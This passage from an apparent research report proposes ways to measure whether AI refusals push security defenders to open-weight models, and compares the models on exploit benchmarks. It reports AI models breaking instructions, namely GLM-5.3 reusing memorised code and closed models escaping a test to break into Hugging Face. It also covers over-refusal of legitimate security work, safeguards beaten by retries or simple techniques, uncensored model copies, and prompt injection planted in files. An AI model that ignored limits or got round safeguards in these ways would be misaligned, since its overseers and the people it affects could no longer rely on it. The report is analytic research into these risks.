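A provider can see that a user has left but not where they went. A gateway such as OpenRouter can see both, although Fradkin notes that it has no data on the use of companies' own apps, such as ChatGPT. An employer can see everything on its own machines, but only for its own staff. Most good studies will need two of these three to cooperate.

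### Requests near a filter's threshold

Many filters score each request and block those above a threshold. If the threshold is 0.80, requests scoring 0.79 and 0.81 are nearly alike, but the filter blocks only the second. A regression discontinuity design compares what the senders of such requests do next.

Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, used this design on 412 million Facebook comments. Facebook's software hid or deleted comments whose scores passed certain thresholds. Among users with no recent violations, a deletion led to 4.6 fewer comments over the next week, compared with an average of about 13 for users just below the threshold. Over four weeks, the estimated loss was 2.0 comments and was no longer statistically significant. Refused security users might also gradually return, so researchers who stopped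 measuring after a week could wrongly conclude that those users had left for good.

In practice the threshold rarely settles the matter alone. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, the company also takes account trust signals into consideration, so two requests with the same score can get different results. Suppose the model refuses 20% of sessions just below the threshold and 80% just above it, and that 7% and 13% of those sessions move to open-weight models. The effect of a refusal is then

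$$\frac{0.13 - 0.07}{0.80 - 0.20} = 0.10$$

Crossing the threshold raises the refusal rate by 60 percentage points and open-weight use by 6, so a refusal caused by crossing the threshold raises open-weight use by 10 points (6 / 0.60).

This comparison can fail if users reword blocked requests. The second version may score just below the threshold, and the "served" group will then include many people the filter has just refused. The study should therefore use only the first attempt at each task.

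A threshold study is also of little use for studying penetration testers. Their requests are probably far above the threshold on a model like Fable 5, which blocks such work by design, so there are no nearly identical served requests to compare them with. The design suits the mistaken and deliberately cautious blocks that affect incident responders. Even there, if a blocked request goes to an older model, the study measures the effect of a transfer, not of a flat refusal. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had the same difficulty, since they could compare deleting a comment only with hiding it.

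Some thresholds apply to accounts rather than individual requests. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says the company may temporarily cut off a user or a whole organisation when suspicious activity through its API passes certain thresholds. A researcher would then have to compare accounts, which gives a much smaller sample than comparing requests.

Only the provider has the scores, but a researcher without them can use chance variation in refusals instead. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) relies on the fact that a model may refuse a prompt once and answer a nearly identical one another time. Kireyev applied this method to 15 models in two public collections of chat logs. For about half of the models that he could measure precisely, a refusal lowered the rate at which users re-engaged by 3 to 17 percentage points. The others showed no distinguishable effect. For one model, refusals seemed to increase re-engagement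 because persistent users kept retrying the same request.

This is the closest published work to a displacement study. It costs about $0.30 per 1,000 conversations, so a gateway could afford to repeat it on security sessions. But it measures whether users re-engage, not where they go if they don't. It may also work less well on today's products, because a filter that scores only the prompt should return the same result for the same prompt every time.

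### Applicants waiting for verified access

When a provider grants verified access in stages, researchers can compare approved teams with similar teams still waiting. Suppose a provider approves 100 security teams in March while 100 similar applicants wait. Over the next two months, the open-weight share falls from 20% to 9% among approved teams and from 20% to 17% among waiting teams. The waiting teams show how much the share would have fallen without access, perhaps because the provider improved its filter for everyone. The estimated effect of access is therefore a fall of 11 − 3 = 8 percentage points.

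The study needs application and approval dates from the provider, and usage records from a gateway or the employers, since the provider can't see open-weight use. The approved applicants and those still waiting also need to be alike, but a provider may approve well-known companies first and leave small consultancies in the queue. If more applicants qualify than the staff can process, the provider could make the groups comparable by assigning places in the queue at random, which would take little effort. Rejected applicants are a poor substitute for waiting ones because the provider had a reason to reject them.

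Waiting for approval can change behaviour. A team that expects approval next week may postpone its exploit work, which makes the waiting group appear less inclined to use open-weight models than it would be if it weren't expecting approval.

Approval doesn't remove every refusal. OpenAI says that approved defenders meet fewer classifier-based refusals in work such as malware analysis and patch validation, but that safeguards remain. If approval also gives defenders a different model, the study will mix the effect of fewer refusals with the effect of a better or worse model.

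Even a well-run version of this study measures how much use a provider can win back, which may be less than the provider lost through refusals. A team that has bought hardware and learned to run a local model may keep using that model after approval. The study also misses teams that left without applying for approval.

A change to the filter can serve the same purpose as an approval. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update on 7 August that cut biology-related transfers by about 85% in the company's tests. If a security filter changed this much on a known date, a researcher could compare users whose usual requests it had started allowing with users whose requests it had always allowed. Fable 5's new security filter of 1 July was unsuitable for this comparison because it arrived at the end of the June suspension.

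### Security teams that log every call

A panel study would follow a group of security teams over time, all with employers who record every call to any model, including models on their own machines. Of the five designs, only this one would let researchers directly observe a move to a local model. The employer also knows which work had permission.

The logging software must detect each provider's refusals. Through Claude's API, a blocked request without a configured fallback returns HTTP status 200, the ordinary code for success, with a stop reason. A program that checks only for error codes will record the request as served. OpenAI returns an error called "cyber_policy", which for some customers can arrive partway through an answer. OpenAI may also suspend a whole organisation over one person's activity unless the company gives each of its users an identifier. Twenty analysts might then switch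 models on the same afternoon because of one suspension, which the panel should record as a single event.

Few employers will hand over security prompts, because these often contain clients' data. Employers might agree to software that classifies each task on site and sends researchers only the type of task, the model, the time and the outcome.

Teams willing to log everything are probably larger and better equipped than most, and more likely to have a local model ready. Some analysts will use a personal laptop to avoid the log. Panel data are also only observational, so the researcher still needs a fair comparison, such as one made by matching nearly identical prompts, as Kireyev did.

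### Randomising the response to a borderline request

An experiment would most convincingly show whether refusals cause users to go elsewhere. The provider could randomly assign users who send borderline requests to one of four responses: full help, clearly labelled partial help, a flat refusal, or a referral to verified access. It could then compare where each group finishes its work. The referral shouldn't name an open-weight model, because that would create the movement the experiment is meant to measure.

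Whether such an experiment is acceptable depends on how dangerous each request is. Anthropic says its low-risk dual-use category, which it does not consider highly concerning, overlaps considerably with its filters' safety margin. An experiment could answer half of the low-risk requests that the filter would otherwise block, so nobody would get less help than they do now.

*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to choose requests. Three security experts rated requests for a proof of concept, a minimal demonstration that a flaw is real, from 1 to 4 by how far a correct answer would take someone towards a working attack. When the researchers gave one AI agent demonstrations rated 4, it built working exploits for 26 of 27 tasks, compared with 15 without them. Demonstrations rated 3 raised its successes from 14 to 17 out of 24.

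They treat requests rated 1 or 2 as safe. But about 18% of pairs of ratings fell on opposite sides of that line, so an experiment should include only requests that every expert rates 1 or 2. There would still be plenty of refusals to study, since five of the seven closed models they tested refused between 28% and 62% of the safe requests, along with every risky one.

Refusing people the model would normally help is harder to justify. No experiment should do it during a live intrusion, because much of the harm would fall on people whose data is being stolen and who never agreed to take part. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues warn that malicious users could exploit randomised moderation. In this study, someone refused by chance could open new accounts until one received full help. The provider should therefore enrol only organisations it has already identified and get their consent. It should keep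 each organisation in the same group for the whole study, so that users can't change their assignment by resending a request.

Kireyev writes that ethical and operational constraints limit such experiments at the leading AI companies, and that outside firms using their models through an API cannot run them. This is probably why the nearest precedent is a laboratory study, *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), in which 480 people rated 3,840 responses ranging from a flat refusal to full help. Partial help reduced negative perceptions by more than half compared with a flat refusal.

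But they measured how willing people said they were to use the model again, not whether people did use it again. Their partial answers were also deliberately vague, with no mention that the model was holding anything back. Answers like that would be a bad idea in security work, because a tester could take a vague answer as a sign that there was nothing to find.

### Surveys checked against logs

Surveys can reach people whose employers would never join a panel. A researcher can describe a concrete job instead of asking whether refusals make people switch: "You are analysing malware for a client, the report is due tomorrow, and the model declines. What do you do next?" Other respondents get versions in which the deadline is longer, the contract forbids outside providers, or a local model is already installed. If people answer differently when the deadline is shorter, the researcher learns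 that time matters without asking people why they switch.

People are not very good at predicting what they will do, so the survey should include some respondents whose logs are available. Suppose 200 panel members answer, and 60 predict that they would use an open-weight model. At their next comparable refusal, 15 of those 60 do so, as do 7 of the other 140. The researcher can then correct a wider survey in which 25% of respondents make the same prediction:

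$$0.25 \times \frac{15}{60} + 0.75 \times \frac{7}{140} = 0.10$$

The corrected estimate is 10%, well below the headline figure of 25%. The correction assumes that people outside the panel misjudge themselves in the same way as people inside it. That is doubtful if panel members are better equipped, because people who already have a local model running can more easily follow through on a plan to use one.

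### How many sessions a study needs

For a simple comparison of two shares $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of sessions needed in each group is roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, meaning a 5% chance of finding an effect when the refusal has none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real.

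If refusals raise the share of sessions that move to open-weight models from 5% to 15%, the study needs about 140 sessions per group. If they raise it from 5% to 7%, it needs about 2,200. An effect one-fifth as large takes about sixteen times as many sessions, so a study that finds no effect may have been too small. The threshold example needs about 390 sessions on each side, because some sessions below the threshold were refused and some above it were not.

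These figures assume that every session is independent. They aren't if one person supplies several, because someone who moved to a local model after one refusal is likely to do so again. With $m$ sessions per user and a correlation of $\rho$ between them, the required number grows by a factor of

$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

With ten sessions per user and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7. Each group then needs about 520 sessions from 52 users to detect the larger effect, or about 8,100 sessions from 810 users to detect the smaller one. Collecting more sessions from the same few people soon stops helping. At this correlation, even unlimited sessions from 20 analysts carry no more information than 67 independent sessions, too few to detect either effect.

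*User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) shows how counting conversations from the same source as independent can affect a significance test. In 450 conversations, GPT-3.5 refused something in 36.0% and GPT-4 in 27.2%. The difference was just significant (p = 0.049), but the p-value rose to 0.079 when the analysis grouped conversations from the same IP address, and the researchers declined to interpret the difference.

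Comparing refused and served sessions from the same user can reduce the number of users the study needs, because each user's stable habits cancel out. But a person who installs a local model after Monday's refusal may use it on Tuesday for work that the hosted model would have served. The comparison would then understate displacement.

Refused sessions also take time to accumulate. If 12.2% of sessions included a refusal, the rate Campbell and colleagues found for competition prompts, a study would need to log about 4,300 sessions to collect 520 refused ones, and about 66,000 to collect 8,100. Most employers couldn't log 66,000 sessions, but a large gateway could.

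### Setting gains against losses

Sometimes a researcher has only total counts from before and after a policy change. Criminologists often work with such data, because extra policing in one neighbourhood may push crime into the next. Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects*, introduced the weighted displacement quotient for this purpose:

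$$\text{WDQ} = \frac{D_a/C_a - D_b/C_b}{R_a/C_a - R_b/C_b}$$

$R$ is the count in the area with the restriction, $D$ the count in a neighbouring area, and $C$ the count in a control area that the restriction doesn't affect. The subscripts $b$ and $a$ mean before and after the restriction. In a study of refusals, $R$ could count security sessions on the restricted model, $D$ security sessions on an open-weight model, and $C$ the same organisations' ordinary coding sessions.

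| Sessions (invented) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted model, security work ($R$) | 1,000 | 720 |
| Open-weight model, security work ($D$) | 200 | 336 |
| Ordinary coding ($C$) | 2,000 | 2,400 |

$$\text{WDQ} = \frac{0.14 - 0.10}{0.30 - 0.50} = -0.2$$

After adjustment for the 20% growth in AI use seen in the control, the open-weight model's gain offsets a fifth of the restricted model's loss. In the raw counts, the offset is nearly half, 136 against 280.

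When the restricted model has lost use, a quotient between 0 and −1 means that the destination gained less use than the restricted model lost, and a quotient below −1 means that it gained more. A positive quotient means that use of both fell, as might happen if teams gave up using AI for the restricted work. *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion* (Guerette, 2009) reports that 572 checks in 102 evaluations of crime prevention projects found displacement 26% of the time and improvement beyond the target, the equivalent of a positive quotient, 27% of the time. Changing models is much easier than moving burglaries to a new area, so these rates may not carry over, but they are a good reason not to assume displacement before measuring it.

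Guerette advises choosing a neighbouring area that offenders could plausibly move to, similar in size to the target and unaffected by other projects. All open-weight traffic on OpenRouter would be far too large to serve as that area, since a few thousand extra security sessions would be undetectable in it. Ordinary coding sessions are a flawed control if refused teams take all their work elsewhere. The quotient is unstable when the restricted model loses little use, because the denominator is then close to zero. It also uses totals, so it can't show that the users who left the restricted model are the ones who arrived elsewhere.

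Researchers should publish the counts along with the result. In Guerette's worked example from Lancashire, England, crime fell from 207 to 110 in the target area and from 178 to 157 nearby, and rose from 308 to 318 in the control area. The guide gives the quotient as 0.411, but these counts produce 0.258. Both figures are positive, so the conclusion holds, but readers can find the mistake only because the guide includes the counts.

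### What to report

A displacement study should publish at least the following:

- how the researchers established that the work had permission, and how many sessions they excluded for lack of proof
- the models and versions, the dates, the type of account and the filters in force
- what counted as a refusal, with transfers to an older model listed separately
- the unit of counting and how long the study followed each user
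- the number of refused and served sessions that ended at each destination, including manual work, abandonment and "unknown"
- which destinations the researchers could not observe
- how they chose the comparison group, and how much each group used open-weight models beforehand
- the number of users and organisations as well as sessions, with margins of error that allow for repeated sessions
- the raw share, the difference from the served group and the diversion ratio, each with its denominator
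- model launches, price changes and policy changes during the study
- who paid for the study, and whether they sell any of the models or destinations in it

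## Comparing the destination with the model that refused

If a tester moves to an open-weight model that does the job equally well, the refusal has cost perhaps an hour. If the second model can't do the job, the refusal has cost nearly all of the help. The recovered value share, the fraction of the refused help's value that a defender still obtains at the destination, captures this difference. Let $v_r$ be the value of the work a team would produce with the refusing model if it had agreed to help, $v_d$ the value with the destination, and $v_0$ the value with no model at all. The share is

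$$\rho = \frac{v_d - v_0}{v_r - v_0}$$

Suppose a team has to write exploits for ten flaws. It would manage two by hand, four with an open-weight model, and seven with the refusing model if that model agreed to help. The recovered share is (4 − 2) / (7 − 2), or 40%. Dividing four by seven gives 57%, which is too high because the team would have written two of the exploits by hand.

Government testers usually switch off a closed model's filters before measuring its ability. Their measurements suit this calculation because $v_r$ is the value of the help the user asked for and didn't get.

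### How far open-weight models trail

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published its first comparison of open and closed models' hacking skills, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It covers two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Each had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as reverse engineering a program or exploiting a website, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. For most of 2025, the institute had measured gaps of six to ten months.

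The open-weight models did worse on a long task. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and takes a human expert roughly 20 hours. In ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was not a leading model for hacking even when it came out.

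GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. The difference would matter to a penetration tester, because a person can take over the planning but may not be able to supply a missing skill.

The open-weight models were cheaper. At advertised prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. A refused user could buy about 70 V4-Pro runs for the price of one Opus run, but extra runs help only if the model sometimes succeeds. A team that buys its own hardware will face different costs.

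The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also concluded that GLM-5.2's hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) includes scores that show how much less capable a model can be when it is a few months behind.

| Model | Exploit development | Hacking puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
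| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |

The exploit test, ExploitBench, uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes it. It then has up to 300 messages to build the most powerful exploit it can, earning partial credit for stages on the way to full control. GLM-5.2 earned 56% of Opus 4.8's score on exploits and 81% on puzzles. On exploits, it also earned 37% of the score of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected defenders.

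Opus 4.8 is a useful comparison because Claude usually transfers flagged requests to it. If Opus 4.8 answers, it will probably help a tester with an exploit more than GLM-5.2 could, but it may refuse too. If the tester could try only one model and scores were proportional to value, GLM-5.2 would be the better choice whenever Opus 4.8 answered fewer than 56% of such requests. In practice, the tester can try Opus 4.8 first and lose only a little time if it refuses.

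The recovered share for a particular task depends heavily on the task's difficulty, so neither a gap in months nor a single score is enough to determine it. CAISI also rates models on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. If the refusing model had that lead over the destination, the results would be as follows.

| Refusing model succeeds | Destination succeeds | Destination as a share of the refusing model |
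|---|---|---|
| 99% | 91% | 92% |
| 90% | 47% | 53% |
| 50% | 9% | 18% |

The same gap between models therefore costs little on routine work and most of the value on hard work.

### Kimi K3 and the autumn models

Moonshot's Kimi K3, which came out in July, narrowed the gap somewhat. The British and American institutes tested it together, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* gives it 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. (GLM-5.2 had scored 21.4% in CAISI's own report two weeks earlier. Scores for the same model can vary between test runs, so a researcher should take both halves of a ratio from the same test.)

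Kimi K3's score was 42% of the leading models' score, but it never reached arbitrary code execution, the stage at which an attacker can run any program on the target. The leading models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. A client who wants proof that a flaw allows a complete takeover would get none from Kimi K3 on these tasks.

Partial credit has a similar effect on the network test. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, 60% as far as the leading models, which reached step 28.5. But it finished the attack in one run out of ten, while the two best publicly released closed models finished it in six and seven, so its completion rate was about 15% of theirs. The 60% figure is more useful to a tester who can take over when the model stalls, and the 15% figure to one who wants to leave an agent running overnight.

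GLM-5.3, whose weights Zhipu published in late August, is the strongest open-weight model in the autumn tests. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry places it level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier, on an index maintained by the research organisation Epoch AI. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported that result in *The Epoch Brief* on 23 October.

Zhipu's own figures for GLM-5.3 look better. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but came behind both on ExploitBench. The two results are compatible because a model can be excellent at finding flaws but less good at turning them into attacks.

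GLM-5.3 is still much better at exploit work than July's results suggest. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave it security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. For about $1,000 of computing, it built a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer, and the method worked against six recent releases. ExploitBench also supplies the fix, so the starting point is similar. Reading files through Firefox is different from running code through V8, but Kimi K3's zero clearly shouldn't be used to estimate GLM-5.3's ability.

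Closed models have also improved. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. With their safeguards off, the two GPT-6 models broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The post includes no open-weight model, so it doesn't provide a ratio. If GPT-6 Astra refused the task and the task was a long attack, a ratio based on this summer's closed models will probably overstate how close an open-weight model comes to the model that refused.

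### What the model contributes and what the software contributes

A test's results may depend more on the harness, the software around a model, than on the model itself. The most useful data on this come from the security firm SRLabs. In *Beyond Fable*, Nohl compared four models as reviewers of two real applications, a financial dashboard with about 150 source files and a voting site with about 85. Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5, an open-weight model, ran in the cloud. Qwen3.6 and Gemma4, two much smaller open-weight models, ran on a laptop, where Qwen3.6 finished reviewing each application in under 90 minutes. Some models reviewed the dashboard twice, once from a single long prompt and once from a series of smaller ones.

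| Findings reported | Dashboard, one prompt | Dashboard, split prompts | Voting site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22 | 43 | 26 |
| GLM-5 | 28 | 54 | 19 |
| Qwen3.6 | Not tested | 49 | 34 |
| Gemma4 | 12 | 17 | Not tested |

Somebody who compared Qwen3.6's 49 findings with Claude's original 22 would conclude that a laptop model was more than twice as good. Most of that difference comes from splitting the prompts:

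$$\frac{49}{22} = \underbrace{\frac{43}{22}}_{\text{splitting, same model}} \times \underbrace{\frac{49}{43}}_{\text{model, both split}} \approx 1.95 \times 1.14$$

The 1.14 also reflects differences in software, because Claude worked in Anthropic's desktop application and Qwen3.6 through a script. Better software doesn't help every model equally. Splitting nearly doubled the findings of Claude and GLM-5 but raised Gemma4's by only 42%.

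These are counts of reported findings, and a model can raise its count with false alarms. Nohl says that penetration testers and a development team checked the quality of the findings, but the counts don't separate real flaws from mistakes. Some of the mistakes were serious. Qwen3.6 called the one-time password checks secure three times where GLM-5 found real problems. GLM-5 also correctly rated as critical a flaw that exposed ballot results without a login, while Qwen3.6 rated it low. But GLM-5 cited output files from scanning tools that did not exist.

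A cloud model, either Claude Opus 4.8 or Fable 5, planned Qwen3.6's reviews from file lists and other descriptions of the applications, without seeing the source code. Fable 5 did this without refusing, and there was no sign that the work was transferred to Opus 4.8. A team whose request Fable 5 refuses can therefore still use it to plan a code review and move only the close reading to a local model, which recovers more than moving the whole job.

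Two models can find the same number of flaws without finding the same ones. SRLabs sorted the findings into 53 categories, and only two were caught by all four models. Lebovic (2026), in *DeepSeek v4 thinks different*, found something similar in ten penetration-testing scenarios, with budgets of 5 million and 25 million tokens. A full score required the model to find and exploit the flaw without human help. DeepSeek V4 Pro was weaker than GLM-5.1 on its own, but the two together exploited more flaws than either alone because DeepSeek approached the scenarios differently.

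Open-weight models seem to come closest to frontier models in defensive investigation. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that tests by the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep put GLM-5.2 on par with leading American models at security investigation and vulnerability discovery. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* (2026) interprets the same tests as supporting a narrow claim about assisted analysis, not parity with Anthropic's Mythos models in exploit development. CAISI's scores support that interpretation.

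*Benchmarking Self-Hosted LLMs for Offensive Security* (McGrath, 2026) can't provide a recovered share because it didn't test a closed model. McGrath ran six open-weight models on hardware belonging to the security firm TrustedSec. Each model had 100 attempts at eight challenges in Juice Shop, a deliberately insecure web shop for training. The models had only two simple tools, five to ten turns, and no program to manage the attack. McGrath treats the pass rates as lower bounds, because better tool descriptions would probably raise them. Three other models were dropped earlier because they could not call the tools reliably. Such a model may be able to identify the right attack but still be useless to a tester until somebody fixes the software around it.

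All six models could describe Juice Shop's flaws before testing it, so some of their successes may reflect memory. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the same problem in GLM-5.3. The security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked the model to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had used code it remembered from the original program. Memory doesn't help with a client's private code, so such scores overstate what a tester would get. Irregular saw closed models do this too, so memory may distort the ratio between models' scores less than the scores themselves.

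### Differences in safeguards

Scale AI, which also produced the study of student defenders, measured how much more permissive open-weight models are than closed ones by sending 1,849 misuse prompts to six models in September (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026, *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*). The leading open-weight model produced a violation on 44% of the prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the two best stayed under 1%.

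In this test, a violation is a response that another AI model judged to be oriented towards attack and specific enough to act on. The other 56% of the open-weight model's responses may include vague answers as well as refusals, so 56% isn't its refusal rate. The test also doesn't show that an authorised tester would get help 44% of the time. People wrote the prompts to represent misuse, using 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate, and each prompt was a single question with a single answer. Penetration testers mostly ask for other things, often through an agent.

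In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, but it never refused during ten exploit-development tasks that it worked through as an agent. Testers with a contract have no malicious purpose to state, so their experience is likely to resemble the ten tasks. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or attacks in the joint test. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios and completed three of them at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, mainly in reverse engineering, but a few repeat attempts were enough to get past the refusals. A study should therefore also log refusals by the destination model.

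Anthropic has also tested GLM-5.3's safeguards. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques bypassed them between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has an interest in this result, but CAISI's and Irregular's tests are consistent with it.

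Users who run their own copy of an open-weight model can remove the safeguards its developer trained into it, and many people share copies with the safeguards already removed. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) identified 8,608 repositories of such models on Hugging Face. In a test, 20 modified models complied with 80.0% of unsafe requests on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models. More than half of the models in the survey came in a file format suited to ordinary home computers.

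The survey shows that modified models are easy to get, but not whether security staff use them. Its search terms included "roleplay", so many of the repositories may serve people who write fiction. Download counts are a poor measure of users, because one person may download a model again for every new machine, and some repositories hide their counts. The survey also found that only one of the 529 models on OpenRouter in October 2025 was uncensored, so a tester who reaches open-weight models through a marketplace is likely to use an ordinary version. Since ordinary versions of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 did the exploit work in these tests without refusing, many testers would have no reason to look for a modified one.

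### Monitoring and confidentiality

With a hosted model, the provider can watch for misuse, improve its filters, ban users and withdraw the model. AISI points out that developers lose these options permanently once they publish a model's weights. Zhipu delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to strengthen its safeguards and at first gave access only to selected security partners. But Axios reports that Zhipu acknowledged it would have no control over what people did with the model afterwards.

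An employer that moves security work to a local model takes over monitoring from the provider. A provider might notice that someone has stolen an analyst's account and is using it for an attack. Nobody outside the organisation can notice this on a local model, so the employer needs its own access controls and request logs. If a hosting firm runs the open-weight model instead, that firm can do some monitoring, but it also receives the data.

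Keeping the data in-house can matter a lot. Attackers can use credentials until someone changes them and software flaws until someone fixes them, which is partly why Hugging Face was glad to have analysed its intrusion on its own machines. Nohl reports that many clients of penetration testers, particularly in finance, government and critical infrastructure, don't want their source code on a cloud service even when a contract protects it.

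Sensitive data can still leave an organization that runs a local model. In the SRLabs method, the source code never leaves the laptop, but file names, the database structure and lists of software components go to the cloud so that Claude can plan the review. The findings go there too, because Claude writes the final report. A list of unpatched flaws may be more sensitive than the code that contains them. A team that wants to keep the list private has to write the report with the local model or by hand, and SRLabs found that larger models wrote clearly better reports.

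### Why weaker safeguards may not make a defender's work more dangerous

Safeguards against misuse reduce harm by stopping people who want to cause it. A penetration tester working under contract does not want to cause harm, so removing those safeguards does not by itself make the tester's work more harmful. The 44% in Scale's test is a reason to worry about who else can use the model, but it is weak evidence about what happens when an authorised tester uses it.

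The tester should worry more about whether the model stays within its instructions. In a separate test, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to output code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so to reach the right answer. In a penetration test, the corresponding instruction might be to attack three servers and leave the rest of the network alone. A model that breaks a rule about remembered code won't necessarily break a rule about which servers to attack, but Irregular sensibly advises organisations to test how well a model obeys restrictions before giving it more freedom. Closed models can fail in this way too, as did the two that escaped OpenAI's test and broke into Hugging Face.

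Incident responders face another danger, because the files they examine may contain instructions that an attacker planted for an AI agent. GLM-5.2 resisted every publicly known attack of this kind that CAISI tried. It also resisted CAISI's custom attacks for longer than other open-weight models did, though not for as long as the American closed models. That difference matters more to a responder than how either model answers a request for ransomware.

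However, a dishonest employee, or an intruder who reaches the machine running the local model, would get the same unrestricted help as the penetration testers. The danger then depends on the organisation's own controls, which a large bank may have and a four-person consultancy may not.

### Estimating the recovered share by task

Most of these tests measured models working alone, whereas the recovered share concerns a team that could do some of the work itself. Let $m_r$ and $m_d$ be the refusing model's and the destination's test scores, and $b$ the score the team would get without either. If the team's successes are unrelated to the models', the destination adds $(1-b)m_d$ and the refusing model would have added $(1-b)m_r$. The baseline cancels, and the recovered share is simply the ratio of the scores:

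$$\rho = \frac{m_d}{m_r}$$

If instead both models solve everything that the team could have solved anyway, only their additional successes count:

$$\rho = \frac{m_d - b}{m_r - b}$$

Real teams are probably somewhere between these two cases. The table calculates both, assuming that the team would score 10% unaided.

| Task | Refusing model → destination | Source | Unrelated successes | Overlapping successes |
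|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security investigation | Leading US models → GLM-5.2 | Axios | About 100% | About 100% |
| Source code review | Opus 4.6 → Qwen3.6 with a cloud planner | Nohl | About 100%, if the findings are real | About 100%, if the findings are real |
| Hacking puzzles | Opus 4.8 → GLM-5.2 | CAISI | 81% | 76% |
| Hacking puzzles | GPT-5.5 → GLM-5.2 | CAISI | 56% | 48% |
| Exploits, with partial credit | Opus 4.8 → GLM-5.2 | CAISI | 56% | 41% |
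| Exploits, with partial credit | Mythos Preview → GLM-5.2 | CAISI | 37% | 24% |
| Exploits that give full control | Leading US models → Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI | 0% | 0% |
| Network attack, steps completed | Leading US models → Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI | 60% | 55% |
| Network attack, finished | Best public closed models → Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI | 14–17% | 0% |

A reader should start with the row closest to the task, then replace the 10% with an estimate for their own team. The models in the table date from the first seven months of 2026, so a newer test of the two models being compared is better than any of these rows.

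The estimate also has to account for the time it takes to set up the new model and check its answers. Suppose the refusing model would have saved an analyst four days on a job and the open-weight model saves three, but setup takes half a day and checking its less reliable answers takes another half. The recovered share is then (3 − 1) / 4, or 50%, instead of 75%. At the next refusal, the model is already running, so the share rises to about 63%. During an intrusion, the half-day lost to setup could matter more than all the time after it, and the share for that incident might be far lower.

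A company's average recovered share depends on which of its tasks the provider refuses. Open-weight models recover the least help on exploit development, which Anthropic blocks on Fable 5 by design, and seem to recover nearly all of it on incident response, which Anthropic blocks by mistake. Suppose 70 of a company's 100 refused tasks are exploit development, with a recovered share of 40%, and the other 30 are incident response, with a share of 95%. If the tasks are equally valuable, the average is about 57%. If the provider then stopped blocking incident response, the average among the remaining refusals would fall to 40%, even though the company would have lost less help overall.

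## Estimating what the same refusals do to attackers

A weak open-weight model is a poor substitute for a refused penetration tester, and also for a refused criminal. The case for refusing rests on the criminal. The removed harm share measures that side of the policy. It is the fraction of an attacker's AI-assisted harm that a refusal prevents after the attacker has tried alternatives. Let $h_r$ be the harm the attacker would do with the refusing model's help, $h_d$ the harm after the refusal, by whatever means remain, and $h_0$ the harm with no AI at all. The share is

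$$\mu = \frac{h_r - h_d}{h_r - h_0}$$

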